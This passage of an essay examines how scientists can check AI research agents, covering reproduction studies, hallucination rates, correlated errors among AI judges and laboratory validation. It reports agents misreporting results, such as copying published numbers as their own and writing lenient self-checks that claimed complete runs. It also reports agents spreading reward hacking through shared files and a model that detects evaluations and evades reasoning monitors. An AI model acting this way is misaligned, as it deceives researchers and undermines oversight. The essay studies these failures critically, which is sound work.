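Many tests use published results, which a model may have seen in training. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the anonymised data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code correctly reproduced 93 per cent of the individual results, and all the results for 78 per cent of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex were 62 and 36 per cent.

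To find out whether memory explained this, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to identify the papers. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11 per cent of them. It also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones. Memory therefore probably contributed little.

A good score on solved problems is weak evidence of how a system will do on new ones. In that study, Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Three newer Claude models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, wrote 45 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' test, and none of the 45 passed the integrity checks. The two results don't conflict, because rerunning someone's code is a much narrower task than designing a study.

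### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction, and scientists can check those scores against measured structures. A research report in prose usually has no such score. One substitute is to ask a language model questions with known answers and count how often it answers wrongly instead of saying that it doesn't know.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this and calls the result the hallucination rate, which leaves out questions the model got right. The leading models differed widely on this measure in the firm's tests of October and November 2026.

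Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If it guessed wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 30, it would give 18 wrong answers and admit ignorance on 12, so about one in five of its answers would be wrong. At a rate of 4 per cent, it would give about one wrong answer in 71. The rate matters less for easy questions, because a model that got 95 right would make only three wrong guesses even at 60 per cent. Research consists largely of questions that nobody has answered yet, so a habit of guessing should do the most harm there.

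### An instrument that can detect the test

Calibration assumes that an instrument behaves the same way under test as it does in use. A kitchen scale, for example, responds to a brass weight the same way it responds to flour. But this assumption can fail. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to limit their pollution fully only during the test.

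Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary work without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of such tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a report on how the model did in safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors, programs that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

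The card doesn't show that the model reports research more honestly when it detects a test. But if the model does, an audit would find fewer errors than ordinary users encounter, and the audit's data wouldn't reveal the gap.

Scientists can make tests harder to detect by hiding them in ordinary work. LIGO's managers did this by adding fake signals to real data. A laboratory could likewise mix a few data sets with known answers into its agents' routine jobs and check the results later. Kosmos's run on the unpublished mouse data came close to this, since the task was real research and its answer hadn't been published.

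### Running the same system again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs on the same question can take different steps. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries, and that the wording of the goal affects what it looks for. Averages vary less between runs. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code's share of correct results stayed between 92.6 and 94.5 per cent over three runs.

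Repeating a run is a weak test if the new run starts from the old conclusion. To check one Kosmos finding, about a set of proteins that becomes scarcer as brain cells deteriorate, its developers gave the claim and the same data to their analysis agent five times. All five runs supported the claim, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the agent had been told what to look for. The developers also tested the finding on data from another study, which is much better evidence.

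Users may be unable to repeat a run if the company withdraws the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down an early code-writing model, also called Codex, which many academic papers had used. After complaints, it let researchers keep access. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models. None of the studies whose code could still run gave results that fully matched the originals.

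A new version of a model is in effect a new instrument. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65 per cent of the integrity checks, Opus 5 passed 60 per cent and Opus 5.5 passed 90 per cent, so the error rate of one version is a poor guide to that of the next. Withdrawing a model does less damage if its work has been saved, because the code it wrote is an ordinary program that anyone can still run.

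Running that code again will repeat any mistake in it. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 collections of code and data that research agents had produced, and in 28 the code didn't do what the paper said. In eight of those, rerunning the code still reproduced the published numbers. In some of the 28, test answers had leaked into the training data, so rerunning the code would give the same inflated score.

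Agents also repeat their mistakes when they check their own work. In one case that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to write a program that checked whether everything was finished. The program reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues found this kind of lenient checking in 58 of the 64 attempts whose records they read.

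The AI judge in that test was consistent, but not necessarily right. It graded every paper four times and gave the same verdict all four times on 90 per cent of the criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers. It was just as consistent but passed twice as many as the first judge. Re-running either judge alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

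### Agents that re-run other people's papers

Agents are more useful for checking published work, because the original data and code are fixed. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, much of the difficulty was getting old code to run. Programs looked for files on the author's computer or needed software that had since changed. Claude Code repaired such faults every time, whereas Codex produced no answer for 27 per cent of the papers.

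These success rates come from favourable material. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that came out identical when people ran them three times. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents worked through 324 finance papers and reproduced only 42 per cent of the main estimates. The agents succeeded more often when they could find the authors' materials, as people did in Miske and colleagues' study. Published results that were only just statistically significant held up less well.

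The ten impossible tasks also exposed a bias. The right answer was to say that the result could not be reproduced, and both agents said so every time when they worked without the published paper. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave them the paper, Claude Code's success on these tasks fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper and present it as their own result. They did slightly better across all the tasks with the paper, so a team that looked only at the total would have seen an improvement. An agent that checks a result should therefore work without seeing the published one.

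*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an agent redid selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. These concerns may reflect many errors in the papers, but they could also be false alarms, which Litvak's test did not count. A physicist has to check each concern to find out. Human-run reproduction sets a low standard for comparison. The same survey cites a 2018 study that could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent of 204 papers in the journal *Science*.

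### What scientists check

The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Several said they check AI answers against the original publications and don't rely on summaries. They worried about confident answers with small errors, and about tools that find only studies that support a favoured idea. They also wanted to know who would be responsible for a mistake, and whether a system had opened confidential files.

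*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who thought aloud while using AI tools to explore the literature. The tools sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so the researchers couldn't easily tell which answers most needed checking. They also had trouble tracing statements to their sources, and a few bad answers could quickly make them lose trust in a tool. They compensated with extra checks, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that the tools often added to the researchers' mental effort instead of reducing it.

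Both groups are too small to show how common these habits are. Checking the original publication is a good way to catch an invented reference or a misread paper. It can't reveal that a number in a new analysis came from the wrong experiment, because finding that error requires opening the files. It also does little to reveal a relevant study the system left out, the kind of gap every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test.

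Scientists can notice what is missing only if they know the subject well enough to expect it. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

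## Independent checks on AI-generated claims

A scientist who doubts an AI system's claim can easily put the same question to another company's system. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using exam questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. For each pair among 71 models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so a scientist who consults only the best systems may be getting the least independent opinions.

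### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often have a panel of AI models grade a piece of work and take the majority verdict. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the formula for the effective number of instruments gives

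$$m=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

The figure would stay below 2.6 no matter how many such models joined the panel. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, because their errors became more alike.

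Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since people disagree about many of the sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the main set would be equivalent to nearly six.

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, but later measurements are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, which is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, so it can miss a blind spot that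 all the models share.

### When agreement does count

If every model gets a question wrong, the failure does less harm when their answers differ, because the disagreement warns the user. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems without seeing one another's work. All four never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 60 competition mathematics problems. They did so on 0.4 per cent of 500 other mathematics problems, 3 per cent of graduate-level science questions, and 14 per cent of a set of questions with up to ten options each.

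Liu explains the difference by how strongly wrong answers cluster. Suppose all four models fail on the same 20 per cent of the problems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of making the most tempting mistake when it fails, all four will make it on 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or about 1.3 per cent, of the problems. If the chance is 90 per cent, all four will make it on 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13 per cent.

Two reviewers who mark a claim as "supported" or "not supported" will agree whenever both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. If several systems analyze the raw data separately and get the same number, their agreement is much better evidence, because they could have gotten many different wrong numbers.

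Agreement among models can also expose a faulty test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study of 37 models, all 37 gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 did so on six others. The study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

### Cheating that spreads

These models all worked alone, but agents in a team often read one another's work, which can make their errors more alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

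When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In the teams, a shared file showed teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. A single sentence could also prompt cheating without an example to copy. Of 68 agents that read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't read it.

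Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30 per cent in networks without them.

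These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A cheat in the file also showed the agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't study agents that check scientific claims, but such agents would face a similar risk if they could see which claims the others had accepted. Checkers can guard against this with little effort by recording their verdicts before they see anyone else's, as the Event Horizon Telescope's four imaging teams did.

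### Checks in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have errors too, but there is little reason for them to match a language model's. Anthropic tested a large set of AI predictions in the laboratory for its August 2026 report, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. Its Claude models designed 1,320 small proteins, each meant to stick to one of 15 target proteins, the way many drugs do. People gave the models instructions at the start and almost no help afterwards.

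Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv says that it received the designs without the names of the models that produced them, and that it measured each design twice. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic calls typical. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design worked, but the laboratories could not confirm any of the 90 designs for the other target.

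The experiment confirmed that the models can design such proteins, but it also showed that laboratory testing was necessary, because nearly three-quarters of the designs failed even though the models had screened them on a computer and submitted only those they predicted would work. Anthropic and Adaptyv both had a commercial interest in a good result, but they said they were releasing the designs and measurements, which lets others look for mistakes. Binding to a target is only the first step towards a drug.

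The largest design runs took 48 hours and used up to 12,500 hours of computing time on specialised chips, and the laboratory tests took weeks. Adaptyv suggests a researcher could run a small project of this kind in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars, but that is a seller's estimate for a hypothetical project.

Anthropic reports a different, much quicker kind of check, in which people and an AI system analysed the same measurements. Claude Opus 5 took 19 minutes to work out from a laboratory's raw files that a chemical sample was 96.4 per cent pure. The laboratory's figure was 96.33 per cent, and its finished report had taken four days. This was a single routine sample, so it is little evidence of how often Claude would be wrong.

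Microsoft's MatterGen is a program that proposes new crystals. In January 2025 its developers announced that they had made one of them, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. In the product, the two metals were arranged at random instead of in the predicted order. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, a re-analysis published in 2026, found that the X-ray measurements fit TaCrO₄, which chemists had described in the early 1970s and which was in MatterGen's training data.

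Microsoft's physical experiment had appeared to confirm the claim, but the X-ray pattern was misread, much as it had been for the A-Lab's robots. The re-analysis used the existing measurements and needed expert time but no new sample. It reached a journal more than a year after the announcement.

### More claims than experiments

Laboratories can test only a small share of what AI systems propose. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), another Anthropic project produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. The laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 met the standard for binding.

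Robots can speed up simple experiments. The same article describes a benchmark in which automated laboratories carried out 4,079 runs in 46,626 minutes, about 11 minutes each. Its organisers chose these tasks partly because they were cheap and quick to repeat. Experiments on cells or animals take far longer, and more computing power doesn't speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice.

DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a survey by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About three-quarters said AI saved them time, on average nearly seven hours a week, and almost nine in ten of those spent some time checking its output. Of all the scientists surveyed, 41 per cent had more untested hypotheses waiting than before. The scientists most often named experiments and data collection as the main thing holding back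 their research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Who answers for the result

Anyone who doubted Leeuwenhoek's report of microscopic animals could write to him or to his eight witnesses. Mo (2026), in *Position*, argues that science still depends on this kind of questioning. We can't see into a colleague's mind, but we accept their account of an experiment because we can ask them questions and a dishonest answer could end their career. An AI agent can also answer questions, but it has no career to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result.

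Mo proposes that research software should automatically record every prompt, output and decision, the model version, and which data each conclusion depends on. The level of checking would depend on the stakes. Programs would run basic checks on everything, people would inspect a random sample and anything the programs flagged, and experts would fully review the most important claims. A named person would be responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

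Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, propose building such records into paper submission systems in a machine-readable format. They also describe a new policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher. Authors no longer have to disclose that AI helped with the writing, but they must describe how they used it in the research and are responsible for the paper's correctness.

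A dispute in September 2026 shows what such records could settle. Anthropic announced that 950 agents, working for 21 hours, had found an uncatalogued repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which the company denies, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. A full log would show whether the agents had read the Copenhagen team's work during the 21 hours, but not what the model had learned in training. It also would not resolve other biologists' objection that finding such a pattern is the easy part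 and that the discovery lies in working out what it does.

Mo admits that the records would cost money, take up storage, add to researchers' paperwork and create privacy problems. The volume of AI-generated papers is a harder objection. The AI system FARS finished a paper about every two and a half hours. If a careful human check takes one person a working day, checking the output of one such system would take about ten people working every day.

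Checking a sample reduces the work but misses errors. If 5 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors. Full review is not fully reliable either. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an experiment at a leading AI conference in which two committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers they both judged. It can also be hard to tell in advance where the stakes are high. Few people would have asked for an expert review of the default settings in S-PLUS, which doubled an estimate of deaths from air pollution.

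Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to check the work, but not the time or ability to do it. Anil Potti's co-authors at Duke all signed his cancer papers, but that didn't expose the altered data. The proposals still seem worth adopting, because a complete record at least makes a later check possible. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace misreported numbers only because they had the agents' files.

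### Instrument, colleague or neither

Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind calls AI "our newest instrument". On this view, scientists remain responsible for their claims, and the AI system needs only a good track record. The history of instruments strongly supports this view. Regnault chose a thermometer without a settled theory of heat, and biologists rely on AlphaFold because it did well on unpublished structures.

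Scientists can justify relying on an instrument by pointing to the theory and testing behind it, and on an expert by pointing to the reasons the expert can give. In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that deep neural networks resemble both but that neither approach fully works for them, so philosophers need a new account of what justifies relying on them.

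In a later paper, Duede argued that a network's opacity matters much less when it only suggests an idea that people then justify in another way. Mo gives an example from knot theory, in which a network pointed to a pattern and mathematicians proved the theorem, so nobody had to trust the network. The protein designs are similar, because laboratory tests showed which ones worked. The argument doesn't help when an agent also analyses the data that are supposed to justify its idea.

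A track record is also harder to interpret for an agent than for AlphaFold, which does one job. An agent may do tasks as different as searching the literature and choosing a statistical method, and a new version may replace it within months. Someone therefore has to decide which past performance counts, which is the generality problem again.

Inkeri Koskinen makes a more basic objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). Nobody in a large collaboration can check everything, so members depend on each other's work. Many philosophers think that this requires trust as well as reliance, and that we can trust only those we can hold accountable. Someone on the team understands an ordinary instrument and can answer for it, but no member can check how an essentially opaque AI system reached its result. The system can't be held accountable either, so nobody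 can vouch for that part of the finding.

Uwe Peters replied in the same year that trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. Mo answered in 2026 that automatic records can do for AI agents some of what reputation and sanctions do for people. A simpler reply is that a scientist who can't explain a system can still take responsibility for testing it, for example on 500 cases whose answers it could not have known. That fills much of the gap for systems like AlphaFold. But when an agent answers a new kind of question, nobody has run such a test, and Koskinen's objection seems right.

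In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI tools that work well may lead scientists to think they understand a subject when they only have access to a system that gives good answers. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or forget that the tools carry assumptions from the people and data behind them. More accurate systems would make these mistakes more tempting, because scientists would have less reason to look further.

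Most users of density functional theory couldn't write the program, and physics hasn't suffered much for it, but some people do understand those programs and find the errors. Scientists who reply that they have always relied on things they don't understand have also relied on people who do. The Google and MIT survey also gives some support to the warning about hypotheses. More than six in ten scientists said AI had broadened their research, yet nearly half said it steered them towards incremental topics with plenty of data and results that are easy to check. Fewer than three in ten had become more willing to take on risky questions. The survey can't show what the scientists would have studied without AI.

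If Messeri and Crockett are right, scientists could also lose the ability to check AI systems. Refuting the claim about MatterGen required people who could interpret an X-ray pattern themselves.
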